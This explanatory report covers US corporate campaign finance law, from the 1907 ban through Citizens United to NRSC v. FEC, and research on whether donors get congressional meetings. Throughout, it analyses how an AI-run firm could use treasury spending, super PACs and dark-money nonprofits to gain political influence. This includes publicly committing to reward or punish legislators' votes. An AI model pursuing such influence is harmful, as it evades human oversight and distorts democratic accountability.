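# Corporate campaign money as a route to political influence for AI-run firms

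## How companies put money into American elections

A company in the United States may not give money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency, but it may spend unlimited amounts on advertisements urging voters to elect or defeat that candidate, as long as it plans them without the candidate's help. A company can therefore influence elections even if nobody who works there has ever met a politician.

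In an AI-run firm, an AI system makes the decisions, including those about political spending, whether or not people formally hold the offices. Lobbying has traditionally depended on personal relationships, and such a firm starts with none. Running an advertisement, however, takes money, a judgement about which race to enter, and some paperwork. How far money can replace people with connections depends on the rules for each channel.

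### Contributions and independent expenditures

A contribution is money, services or anything else of value that a donor gives to a candidate, party or political committee. Federal law caps most contributions and bars some donors from making them. An independent expenditure instead pays for a message to voters, and it has no dollar limit. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the federal rules, sets two conditions in *Making independent expenditures*. The message must expressly advocate the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, and the spender must not have made it in cooperation with, or at the suggestion of, a candidate or party. Express advocacy includes phrases such as "Smith for Congress" and any message that a reasonable person could read only as a call to elect or defeat someone, whatever its author intended.

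If a company coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, through contact or shared planning, the spending becomes a contribution, and an otherwise lawful advertisement becomes unlawful. The FEC's test for coordination has three parts, and a message must meet all of them. Suppose a company buys a television advertisement praising a Senate candidate, to run in the candidate's state a month before the election. The advertisement meets the first part because someone other than the campaign paid for it, and the second because it names a Senate candidate within 90 days of the vote. The third part concerns conduct. The advertisement meets it if the campaign asked for the advertisement, or if the company proposed it and the campaign agreed. It also does so if the campaign had a material say in the content, audience or timing, or if the two sides had a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans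 or needs. A shared vendor, or a new employee who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days, can also create coordination by passing on inside information that shapes the advertisement. The test does not require a formal agreement.

A company can mostly use public information in its advertisements without legal risk. Building an advertisement from a candidate's speeches, press releases and website does not meet the coordination tests for discussion, involvement, vendors or former staff. The company can also ask a candidate in writing for a position on a bill, and the reply does not count as coordination so long as it leaves out campaign plans and needs. These rules suit a firm with no political contacts fairly well, since the legal risk comes from closeness to a campaign.

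### The ban of 1907

The ban on direct corporate gifts is much older than companies' freedom to spend on elections. Briffault, in *The Surprising Survival—So Far—of the Corporate Contribution Ban*, traces the ban to the late nineteenth century. Civil service reform had made it harder for parties to collect money from government employees, and very large firms with a stake in tariffs and regulation could replace that money. Elihu Root, a corporate lawyer who later became Secretary of State, argued in 1894 that such gifts created "a debt to be recognized and repaid with the votes of representatives".

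Root's side lost that argument in New York, but scandal revived it a decade later. Press reports revealed that Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign had taken more than $1 million (around $35 million in 2024 money) from corporate sources. In 1905 a New York legislative committee found that three big insurers had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to the Republican Party and its officeholders. The insurers' executives had been using company money for their own ends, including to seek laws that would make it harder for policyholders to sue them.

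The Tillman Act (U.S. Congress, 1907) banned corporations from giving money in elections for president or Congress. A company that broke the law faced a fine of up to $5,000. Officers and directors who consented to the gift faced a fine of $250 to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Congress later widened the ban, extending it in 1925 to anything of value, including loans and free services. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, aimed mainly at labor unions, added independent spending by both unions and companies. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending by companies but left the ban on contributions in place. The present statute, the U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations*, still contains the invalidated wording about expenditures. It also forbids any officer or director to consent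 to a prohibited contribution, so the law applies to the people who approve a company's payments as well as to the company.

By Briffault's count, federal appeals courts and state supreme courts upheld contribution bans of this kind at least ten times between 2010 and 2024. The courts were mainly concerned that shareholders may object to the contributions and that donors could use companies to get around the limits on individuals. Anyone able to form companies cheaply could easily do this, since each new company could have its own limit. Briffault doubts that these arguments will survive for long, because the Supreme Court is increasingly sceptical of campaign finance rules.

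### The channels open to companies and their executives

A company PAC, legally a "separate segregated fund", is a committee through which people connected to a company give limited sums to candidates. The company may pay the running costs from its treasury, under the rules in the FEC's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)*, but the money for candidates must come from voluntary gifts of at most $5,000 per person per year. The FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation* limits whom the PAC may ask at any time to salaried managers and professionals, stockholders, and the households of both. A firm with almost no staff would have few people to ask beyond its stockholders. It would also struggle to qualify for the usual PAC limits, which require contributions from more than 50 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

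A company can instead make independent expenditures directly from its own treasury. Any advertisement it buys must name the company as the payer, and on radio and television a representative must state that the company is responsible for it. The company must report spending of $10,000 or more to the FEC within 48 hours, and much smaller sums within 24 hours just before an election. Foreign nationals may not make these expenditures, and a company that sells to the federal government may not make them while its contract runs.

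Many companies would rather pay someone else to advertise. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from companies and individuals, but it makes only independent expenditures and may not give money to candidates. Under the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a group must register within ten days of passing $1,000 in receipts or spending for the year, and a named treasurer signs the form. Super PACs report their donors, though the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the money's original source may remain undisclosed.

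Politically active nonprofits are usually "social welfare" organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets them campaign as long as politics is not their primary activity. There is no fixed percentage limit; Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, describes how the IRS weighs money, staff time and purpose in each case. These groups generally do not disclose their donors to the public, so they are the main source of dark money, which is election spending whose original source is not public. A nonprofit can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports only the nonprofit's name. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, finds that spending by groups that hide their funders keeps rising.

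Trade associations, which fall under section 501(c)(6), pool dues from firms in one industry. They may lobby without limit and campaign under the same "primary activity" rule. An association's PAC may also ask a member firm's managers and stockholders for contributions, but only with the firm's approval, and a firm may approve only one association a year. Dues are also useful to a firm without staff because they help pay for people who already know legislators.

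Executives can also give their own money to as many candidates as they like. The money must be their own because federal law prohibits contributions in the name of another, according to the FEC. Gifts to parties may now do more for a candidate, because on June 30, 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, think the ruling may make parties more appealing to donors. Companies still may not contribute to the parties' accounts for coordinated spending (Ballard Spahr, 2026), and the limits on company PACs have not changed (Covington, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026).

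The FEC's *Contribution limits* lists the main limits for 2025 and 2026. A primary and a general election count separately, and the company PAC figures apply to PACs that have met the 50-contributor condition.

| Whose money | To a candidate | To a national party committee's main account | To a super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company treasury | None allowed | None allowed | No limit |
| Company PAC | $5,000 per election | $15,000 a year | No limit |
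| An executive, personally | $3,500 per election | $44,300 a year | No limit |

### From money to capture

Capture occurs when laws or regulators shift toward the interests of the firms they exist to govern. Spending amounts to capture only if it changes what officials do, and election money might do that in three ways.

A firm could use campaign money to change who wins an election. It would find a race in which one candidate already favors the policy it wants, then pay for advertisements that move enough votes to decide the result. The winner would not need to feel grateful to the firm or even know that it exists. But the advertisements have to work in that particular race, the firm has to judge the candidate's views correctly, and one seat rarely decides whether a bill passes.

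Money could also influence incumbents who are not yet in danger of losing. A legislator who expects a super PAC to attack opponents of a bill may vote for it to avoid the attack or in the hope of support. This can cost very little, because the money goes unspent if the legislator gives way in advance. But legislators must know that the money exists and what its owner wants, so a firm that hides its spending completely loses much of its power to threaten them.

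Root's "debt" belongs here, as does what the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls dependence corruption, in which politicians come to rely on private funders and policy drifts toward those funders without any bargain. Laufer (2024), in *Dependence Corruption and Democracy*, contrasts this idea with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that spending without prearrangement carries no risk of an exchange of money for official acts. Lessig grants that truly independent spending poses a low risk of dependence, but he objects to treating gifts to super PACs as the same thing. The Court's argument is a good reason to doubt that independent spending involves explicit deals, but it does not rule out influence through fear or hope, because a legislator can anticipate spending without making a deal with anyone.

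The remaining route is access, which means a meeting with a legislator or senior aide. A donor who gets one can explain how a clause would affect the business or offer replacement wording. Access does not guarantee influence, because the legislator may listen and do nothing. A firm without people looks weakest here because someone has to attend the meeting.

### Degrees of AI control

In the weakest case, which barely counts as "AI-run," an AI ranks the races and drafts a political budget, and human managers decide. In a stronger case, the AI decides, and the company's directors and officers approve what it proposes. In the extreme case, called an algorithmic entity, software controls a legal entity and no human has the power to overrule it. Some legal scholars think American company law already allows this.

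A manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it has left the decisions to the AI, even though the company's records look the same as before. Job titles are a worse guide to who decides than whether anyone at the firm can refuse a payment and sometimes does.

Each channel raises three separate questions for an AI-run firm: whether the law permits the payment, which steps need a human being, and what the money achieves. Often a firm faces an obstacle on one question but not on another. An AI-run firm with human officers may lawfully set up a company PAC, but the fund stays empty until people choose to give to it. The same firm can pay for an independent expenditure entirely from its treasury and needs a person only for a few acts, such as voicing the disclaimer, but the advertisement may not change any votes.

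The effects of corporate campaign money are hard to establish. Companies have good reason to back candidates who already agree with them, so a legislator who receives a company's support and then votes the way it wants might have voted the same way without that support.

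## Citizens United and the rulings that followed it

Congress banned corporate spending on elections in 1947. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in 2010 by extending the reasoning of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which had not dealt with the corporate ban.

### Giving and spending in Buckley

The law at issue in *Buckley* followed revelations about Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign. Justice Elena Kagan describes one episode in her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The Nixon administration had decided against raising price supports for milk, but Nixon changed his mind after meeting dairy industry leaders. He told aides to have the dairymen reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before the White House announced the increase. The dairymen agreed, and the money began to arrive.

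In 1974 Congress capped gifts to a candidate at $1,000 per election and also limited independent spending. The Supreme Court upheld the limits on gifts and struck down the limits on independent spending. The justices reasoned that both limits restrict speech, because reaching a large audience costs money. They considered spending limits far more severe because these reduce how much a speaker can say and how many people hear it, while a donor who has given the maximum can still speak about the candidate in other ways.

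The justices also saw less danger in independent spending. They accepted limits on gifts to candidates as a way to prevent corruption or its appearance, and they worried mainly about the quid pro quo, an official act in exchange for money, as with the milk subsidy. A large gift can be one side of such a bargain, but an advertisement planned without the candidate may be of little use to the campaign, and a spender and a candidate who never talk cannot easily agree on terms. The Court rejected equality as a reason for limiting spending, holding that government may not quiet some speakers to make others relatively louder.

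The Court treated spending that a supporter arranges with a campaign as a disguised contribution, so independence became the dividing line. The justices wrote only that independent spending did not "presently appear" to pose dangers comparable to those of large contributions, which left room for later evidence.

### The corporate ban before 2010

Congress re-enacted the separate ban on company spending four months after *Buckley*. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on corporate spending about referendums, but a footnote left open whether company spending on candidates might corrupt. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Court upheld a state law that made it a felony for a company to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate. The majority worried that corporate spending could distort elections, because companies build up wealth with the help of legal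 advantages such as limited liability and perpetual life, and the size of that wealth has little to do with how many people share the company's political ideas.

A 2002 law widened the federal ban to cover broadcasts that merely named a candidate shortly before an election. In January 2008, this rule became a problem for Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation with a budget of about $12 million a year. It had made a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and a cable company had offered to carry the film on demand for $1.2 million. Citizens United feared prosecution and sued. At first it argued for narrow exceptions, for example for films that viewers choose to watch or for nonprofits that get nearly all their money from individuals. The Supreme Court asked for a second round of argument on whether to overrule *Austin*,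 and overruled it by five votes to four in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010).

### The majority's reasoning

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, argued that the value of political speech to voters does not depend on who pays for it. A law that forbids a message because the speaker is a company therefore needs the same strong justification as any other ban on political speech. He considered and rejected three justifications.

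Kennedy answered the distortion argument by pointing to newspapers and television networks, which are often rich companies too and whose opinions may have little public support. Congress had exempted them from the ban, but if corporate wealth were reason enough to silence a speaker, Congress could silence them as well. He added that the ban was a poor way to target wealth, since more than three quarters of the corporations that pay federal income tax take in less than $1 million a year.

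Kennedy wrote that corporate executives routinely advise members of Congress and presidential administrations, often in private. Smaller companies may not be able to afford lobbying, and the ban also kept them from objecting in public. He was thinking of small businesses and nonprofits, but his argument applies to any company without connections in Washington.

Kennedy settled the question of corruption, which earlier cases had left open, by writing that independent expenditures, including those by companies, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". He noted that 26 states already let for-profit companies spend independently, and that the government did not claim this had corrupted those states' politics. He also noted that the record in an earlier case, more than 100,000 pages long, contained no direct example of a legislator trading votes for such spending.

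This is fairly weak evidence, because people who trade votes for money try not to leave records. In *Buckley*, the Court had accepted that no one could reliably measure how common such deals were. The conclusion depends more on Kennedy's definition of corruption, which covers only the exchange of official acts for money. He argued that politicians naturally favor their supporters, so influence and access are not corruption. Under this definition, a legislator who changes a vote out of fear of a company's advertisements, without any deal, is not corrupt, although the company may have controlled that vote.

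Finally, the government argued that shareholders who disagree with a company's politics should not have to pay for its speech. Kennedy answered that they could object "through the procedures of corporate democracy", and that the law was a poor way to protect them. It covered only some media at certain times, yet it also applied to companies with a single shareholder, which have no dissenting shareholders to protect.

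### Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by three colleagues, began by objecting that the case did not raise the question the majority answered. Citizens United had dropped its claim that the law was invalid for every company, and its lawyer had conceded that the law could apply to General Motors. The lower court had therefore gathered no evidence on how the ban affected companies in general. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that judges can choose a narrow ground only if they think it is correct, so the majority, having rejected the group's narrower claims, had to decide the broader one. Roberts is right that a court may not rule on a ground it believes to be wrong. But Stevens's complaint about evidence still has merit, because the majority settled a factual question about all companies in a case about one nonprofit and its film.

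Stevens also denied that the law silenced anyone, because Citizens United had a PAC with millions of dollars and could have used it to promote the film at any time. Kennedy answered that a PAC is a separate association, so the corporation itself still could not speak.

This disagreement matters more to an AI-run firm than any other in the case. The majority's rule lets the firm pay for election advertisements from its own revenue. If Stevens had prevailed, the firm would have had to fund them with voluntary contributions to a company PAC, which would be hard to raise with almost no staff.

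The dissenters also disputed the majority's view of corruption. Stevens cited substantial evidence that many companies' independent expenditures had become nearly interchangeable with direct gifts for striking deals with politicians. A candidate knows who paid for a helpful advertisement even if the campaign did not help plan it. Kennedy replied that there was little evidence such spending even earned a politician's goodwill, and that bribery law already covered any deal prosecutors could prove.

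Finally, Stevens thought legislatures could treat companies differently from people in elections, since companies cannot vote or run for office. The majority answered that a state may not make companies give up free speech in exchange for limited liability and the other advantages of incorporation.

### Disclosure and shareholders as safeguards

Eight of the nine justices upheld the rules that make spenders identify themselves in advertisements and report to the FEC. Kennedy wrote that prompt online disclosure would let shareholders check whether a company's political speech served its profits, and let citizens see which officials were "in the pocket" of moneyed interests. He also observed that no earlier system had combined corporate independent spending with effective disclosure. He was therefore predicting that disclosure would work as a safeguard, and it fails wherever donors can hide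 behind other organizations.

Stevens doubted that shareholders could do much about a company's political spending. Their votes and lawsuits give them little control over managers in practice, and most households that own stock hold it through mutual funds and pension funds, which makes a single company's spending hard to follow. Shareholders who sell their stock in protest do so after the company has already spent their money on the advertisement.

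Even attentive shareholders would protect themselves rather than the public. They have good reason to stop managers from wasting company money on personal causes, as the insurance executives of 1905 did, but much less reason to stop spending that raises profits at the public's expense. If they applied Kennedy's test, which is whether the speech advances the company's interest in making profits, they would approve that spending. Shareholder control therefore offers little defense against capture, whether people or AI run the company.

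Shareholder objections are about as effective a safeguard in an AI-run firm with many human shareholders as in any other company. If the firm has one owner who is content to leave politics to the AI, nobody else has standing to object. In an algorithmic entity, there might be nobody able to act on a complaint. Kennedy assumed that companies are associations of citizens, and none of the rulings described here concerned a firm without human decision-makers.

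### SpeechNow and the super PAC

*Citizens United* allowed companies to buy their own advertisements, but it did not decide whether many donors could pool unlimited sums in one committee. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that question two months later in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010).

David Keating, the president of a small group called SpeechNow.org, wanted to raise money from individuals for advertisements about candidates' records on free speech. The group had planned advertisements against two members of Congress that would cost about $12,000 to make and about $400,000 more to show often enough for the target audience to see them at least ten times. One supporter was ready to give $110,000, but because the group counted as a political committee, no individual could give it more than $5,000 a year.

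The FEC defended the limit by arguing that candidates feel grateful to such groups and give their donors preferential access. The judges thought *Citizens United* had ruled out this argument. They reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a contribution that pays only for independent spending, because the candidate receives nothing that could be traded for favors. They concluded that the government had no valid interest to weigh against the donors' freedom of speech, and struck down the limit. They saw no need to decide whether it mattered that Keating alone chose what the group would say.

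The argument depends on its premise holding for donors as well as spenders, which is open to doubt. In *Buckley*, the Court considered spending safe because the spender and the candidate had not arranged it together. But a donor to a super PAC may know the candidate well and tell the candidate about the gift, even if the committee's staff plan every advertisement on their own. The judges did not weigh evidence on this point because they took it as settled law that independent spending does not corrupt, whatever the facts about particular donors.

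The ruling covered only gifts from individuals. Later in 2010 the FEC accepted that companies and unions could also give unlimited amounts to such committees. The Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* notes that these are now called super PACs. The judges upheld the requirements that they register, appoint a treasurer, keep records and name donors. They held that voters have an interest in knowing who pays for speech about candidates, and that disclosure helps expose illegal foreign money.

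A super PAC does much of the remaining work for a firm without political staff. The firm can send money to a committee whose staff already know how to choose advertising agencies and television slots, and how a particular district votes.

### Montana's challenge

After *Citizens United*, Montana's supreme court upheld the state's own ban on corporate spending in state elections. The judges did not dispute the federal ruling. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Supreme Court Rules Corporations Can Spend in State Elections* (2012), they argued that a state could still forbid corporate spending if it had strong enough proof that the spending corrupted politics, and they believed Montana had such proof. A passage reproduced by Oxford University Press lists the reasons they thought the state especially vulnerable, including its sparse population, its dependence on farming and mining, and its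 cheap campaigns.

Three corporations appealed. In *American Tradition Partnership, Inc. v. Bullock* (2012), five Supreme Court justices reversed the state court in a one-page opinion, without full briefing or oral argument. They wrote that *Citizens United* plainly applied to the Montana law, and that the state's arguments had either failed in that case or did not show that Montana's was different.

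Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for four justices, argued that even someone who accepted *Citizens United* should let Montana's findings stand. The state court had examined local history and concluded that corporate spending had led to corruption or its appearance. By refusing to consider those findings, the majority turned a claim about how politics works, which *Buckley* had qualified with the word "presently," into a rule that evidence from a single state could not rebut.

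*Bullock* matters to a firm with a modest budget because state races are often much cheaper than federal ones. The Montana judges saw low campaign costs as a reason to keep companies out, but those costs also give a company seeking influence a reason to start with state races. States have since looked for other ways around the ruling, including changing the powers they grant to corporations.

### Independence as a legal condition

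These rulings all allow unlimited spending only if the spender acts independently of the candidate. A company with no political contacts may therefore buy the same advertisements and give the same sums to super PACs as a company whose chief executive knows senators personally.

The independence requirement applies only to the spending, not to the company's whole relationship with a politician. An executive may know a senator well, lobby the senator's office on a bill and still pay for advertisements, as long as the campaign has no part in them. A well-connected company can therefore have both access and spending, while an unknown company has only the spending.

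Independent spending also has a drawback, which the Court relied on in *Buckley*. An advertisement planned without the campaign may repeat what the candidate is already saying, or raise a subject the candidate would rather avoid. Every independent spender faces this problem, but a company that employs people with campaign experience can probably better guess what will help the candidate.

The Court assumed that there is little danger of a bargain without a private arrangement, but a company with no political connections could offer a bargain publicly. It could publish a list of the votes it cares about, then reliably spend for legislators who voted its way and against those who did not. Legislators could read the terms without meeting anyone from the company. Interest groups already publish similar scorecards. An AI-run firm might find it easier to make such a policy believable if it could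 show that it followed a fixed rule. None of these cases settled whether legislators would respond.

### NRSC v. FEC and the value of connections

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what political parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates. For 2026, those limits ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. Two Republican party committees had brought the case in 2022 with JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, and Steve Chabot, then a member of the House. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government agreed with the challengers, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer to defend the limits alongside the Democratic Party's committees.

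The Court had upheld the same limits in 2001, partly to stop donors from using parties to get around the cap on gifts to candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that the government may prevent such evasion but thought other rules already did enough. The law limits what donors may give a candidate directly, and if they tell a party to pass money on to a particular candidate, it counts as a gift to that candidate. Parties must also disclose what they receive and spend. Kavanaugh added that most states let parties coordinate freely and that no evidence of corruption through evasion had emerged there. Kennedy made the same kind of argument in 2010, and both arguments have the same weakness, since an absence of proven deals may mean only that nobody found them.

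Kavanaugh also pointed out that parties had lost ground to outside groups. In the 2024 election cycle, PACs of all kinds, including super PACs, raised more than $15.7 billion, while parties raised $2.7 billion. Kagan replied in her dissent that the Court itself had created the imbalance by allowing unlimited outside spending.

Her main argument was about how candidates raise money today. A presidential candidate can form a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the party's committees in all 50 states. One donor can then write a single check for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for the candidate's primary and general elections, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. Until June 2026 the party could spend very little of this money on the candidate's own bills. Now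 it can pay for all of them, including advertisements, rent and catering. The donor does not have to say where the money should go, so the rule against directed gifts does not apply.

Kavanaugh answered that a party may spend the money it receives as it likes, and that a donor's mere hope of helping one candidate is not corruption. He is right that the donor has no legal control over the money, but Kagan's example does not require any. A candidate could offer a favor in return for a check to the joint committee, and the party would have strong reason to spend the money on a candidate who raises so much.

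The ruling helps parties and their candidates most, followed by rich individuals. It does little for companies because the ban on treasury gifts and the limits on company PACs remain. An AI-run firm could benefit indirectly if it had wealthy human executives who chose to give their own money, but an algorithmic entity with no such people could not use this channel.

Hong and colleagues expect joint fundraising to grow, and super PACs and politically active nonprofits to remain popular. If they are right, the advantage will go to firms whose executives can write large personal checks and attend the events where candidates ask for money.

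Kavanaugh noted that the decision did not address the limits on coordination by outside groups, such as companies and super PACs. Kagan warned that, given the Court's recent record, it might strike down those limits too. If it did, companies could plan advertisements with a candidate and still spend without limit. A firm without contacts in a campaign would keep its current rights, but competitors with contacts could ask the campaign what to say and when, and their money would probably buy more.

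## The experiment on whether donors get meetings in Congress

The justices disagreed about whether campaign money earns a politician's goodwill, and neither side had much evidence. Political scientists have also found the question hard to answer, because donors tend to support legislators who already agree with them, which can make money look more effective than it is. Money can also look less effective than it is when a group gives mainly to legislators who doubt its cause, since the group may seem to get little in return even if its gifts persuade some of them.

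Kalla and Broockman got around this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) with a randomized experiment on congressional offices. An advocacy group asked each office for a meeting and randomly varied whether it told the office that the people who would attend were campaign donors.

### The request

The group was CREDO Action, a liberal organization with about 3.5 million members, which wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it approached the 191 representatives from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district it first found around a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. It warned them that it might tell the representative's office about their donations.

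Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 sets of three. They matched the legislators in each set as closely as possible on environmental voting, ideology, years in Congress, support for an earlier version of the bill, Barack Obama's share of the local vote and the number of CREDO members nearby. A computer then picked one office in each set to hear about the donations. CREDO dropped one of the other offices after an employee sent it an email meant for a different legislator, which left 64 "donor" offices and 127 "constituent" offices.

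CREDO emailed the request to each legislator's scheduler. In one version, the subject line mentioned "local campaign donors" and the text called them "active political donors". The other version used "local constituents" and "concerned constituents" instead. Both asked for 30 minutes with the legislator, in person or by phone, or else with the chief of staff, a legislative assistant or the district director. CREDO gave no names or donation amounts, and it did not say that anyone had donated to this particular legislator. If an office did not reply within three business days, CREDO sent a single reminder. Its employees answered questions from a script. If the script did not cover a question, a colleague who did not know which email the office had received wrote the answer.

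Everyone CREDO brought to a meeting was a donor, whichever email the office had received. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of telling an office about donations and does not measure what would happen if non-donors started giving. Kalla and Broockman caution that an office might take the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

Before looking at the results, Kalla and Broockman ranked the possible outcomes by the seniority of the person at the meeting. A meeting with the legislator ranked highest, followed by the chief of staff, then the legislative director or deputy chief of staff. Below them came legislative assistants and district directors, who work on policy, and then other local staff, who rarely do. The lowest rank was no meeting, which also covered cases where an office didn't reply within three weeks. Two people who did not know which email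 each office had received sorted the responses into these ranks.

### The results

Press accounts often report that only 2.4 percent of offices offered constituents a meeting with the legislator or the chief of staff. For donors, the figure was 12.5 percent, about five times as high. Each row of the table gives the share of offices that offered a meeting with someone of that rank or higher.

| Official offered, at this rank or above | "Constituents" | "Donors" | p-value |
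|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Any staff member | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

These are shares of all the offices that CREDO asked. TIME reported them as shares of the 86 meetings that offices granted, which understates how often senior officials attended those meetings.

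The donor label affected whom the visitors met more than whether they got a meeting. It raised the share of offices offering a meeting with a senior official by about 13 percentage points. The share offering any meeting rose by only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the increase in senior meetings seems to have come from offices that would otherwise have sent someone junior.

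The p-values come from a method called randomization inference. Kalla and Broockman started by assuming that the label made no difference, so every office would have responded the same way to either email. Any gap between the two groups would then be due to chance in which offices got which email. They simulated the random draw many times, picking one office in every set of three, and recorded the gap each time. The p-value is the share of simulated draws that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. For a meeting with the chief of staff or someone higher, that share was about 6 in 1,000.

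Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce an impressive result by chance. A strict correction for this lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the two results for senior staff still pass. The result for members of Congress does not pass even the usual threshold. A single test of the whole ranking gave a p-value of 0.05, which is weaker evidence than the headline comparison suggests. The p-values in the table are also one-sided, meaning they count only chance differences that favor donors, so two-sided tests would give larger values.

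The evidence that the donor label helped is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 12.5 percent figure is 8 offices out of 64, and the 2.4 percent figure is 3 out of 127. If two of those eight offices had sent a junior aide instead, the donor figure would have been 9.4 percent.

For a firm seeking a particular meeting, the low success rate matters as much as the ratio. Seven in eight offices that were told about the donors still didn't offer a meeting with the legislator or the chief of staff. CREDO stopped after two emails to keep the experiment clean, and Kalla and Broockman think a more persistent group would have won more meetings.

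### Why offices might favor donors

Kalla and Broockman offer several explanations for their result, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. The most obvious is that legislators hope to raise money from people known to donate. Legislators may also want to stop a donor from funding an opponent. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, the researchers' summary for the journal that published the experiment, adds that an office might have read the word "donors" as an implicit threat.

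Other explanations have little to do with fundraising. Staff may assume that donors know more about policy than other constituents or feel more strongly about the bill. A legislator might treat donors as a guide to what the party's other activists want.

If congressional offices grant meetings in the hope of future donations, a donor could get meetings with many legislators after giving to only a few. Kalla and Broockman argue that earlier research may have missed this effect because it compared legislators who received a donor's money with those who did not, and both groups might meet with the donor. They compare this to judging the role of guns in robbery only by the guns that robbers fire.

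The researchers looked for signs of fundraising pressure. In an interview with the Sunlight Foundation, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Experiment proves $$$ does indeed buy access in Washington D.C*, they said that legislators in competitive districts were no more responsive to donors than those in safe ones. Nor were legislators who had raised more money in the past. This is only slight evidence against the fundraising explanation, because the experiment produced so few senior meetings that it could have detected only a large difference, and because even legislators with safe seats raise money for their party.

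In the same interview, Kalla and Broockman argued that the result should surprise Justice Kennedy, who had seen little evidence that independent spending earned even goodwill. The experiment does weaken the general idea that legislators don't care about money given elsewhere, since the email never said that this legislator had received any. But Kennedy was writing about independent expenditures, and a scheduler who reads "campaign donors" will probably think of people who give to candidates. *Evidence that Legislators Grant Special Access to Donors* notes that most of the attendees were small grassroots donors and that none mentioned a large gift to a super PAC. Kennedy also held that access is not corruption, so stronger evidence that donors get meetings would not have changed his legal conclusion.

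### When the donor label does not help

In May 2019, three political scientists at the University of California, Riverside, ran a similar experiment on local government. They emailed council members in 1,392 municipalities across California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania and asked each for a copy of every email the member had received in the past week. The sender was an invented resident who claimed to be either a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Some of the requests also cited the state's public records law and mentioned a lawyer.

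The supposed donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely than the voters to get a reply and 1.3 points less likely to get the records, but both gaps were well within the range of chance. Citing the law raised the chance of a reply by 9 points. Given the experiment's margin of error, donors are unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about 4 points in getting a reply, compared with the 10-point gap for chiefs of staff in Congress.

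The two results are compatible because the requests were so different. State law obliges most municipalities to hand over records, and staff members wrote most of the replies. A member of Congress has no duty to meet anyone and very little time to offer. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* (Liu 2022) cites a late-1970s congressional commission that found the average representative spent 1.1 percent of the workweek with interest groups. Being identified as a donor is likely to help most when officials have something scarce to give and can choose who gets it. The municipal emails also came from a single stranger, while in the congressional experiment an established group vouched for the donors.

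The conflict with an earlier study of Congress is harder to explain. Chin, Bond and Geva (2000), in *A Foot in the Door*, gave 69 congressional staffers a simulated scheduling exercise in Washington in 1996. The staffers clearly favored requests from constituents, but a connection to a PAC made no significant difference.

One way to reconcile this with the CREDO experiment is that donating may help constituents much more than it helps outsiders. Both of CREDO's emails described local people, so Kalla and Broockman could not compare the effect of being a donor with the effect of living in the district. Schedulers may also be less sympathetic to a PAC than to a dozen local residents who happen to give money.

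The other possibility is that staffers behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that presented 436 congressional staffers with hypothetical meeting requests and found them no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. In *Outsourced Congress*, an earlier account of this survey, Furnas (2020) wrote cautiously that staffers do not "admit to preferring donors over others". The offices that CREDO approached did not know about the experiment and had to commit real time, so their behavior is better evidence of how schedulers treat donors. Still, two exercises of larger or comparable size found no advantage, which is a reason to doubt that the true effect is as large as fivefold.

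Records of real lobbying fit the idea that money and access go together, at least among allies. American lobbyists who work for foreign clients must report both their contacts with officials and their own campaign contributions. Liu used these reports from 1998 to 2019 to find requests for meetings with members of Congress, and trained software to sort them into successes and failures. The lobbyists asked almost exclusively to see legislators they had given money to. Donors were more likely than non-donors to get access, but only to legislators who belonged to their own party and had similar views.

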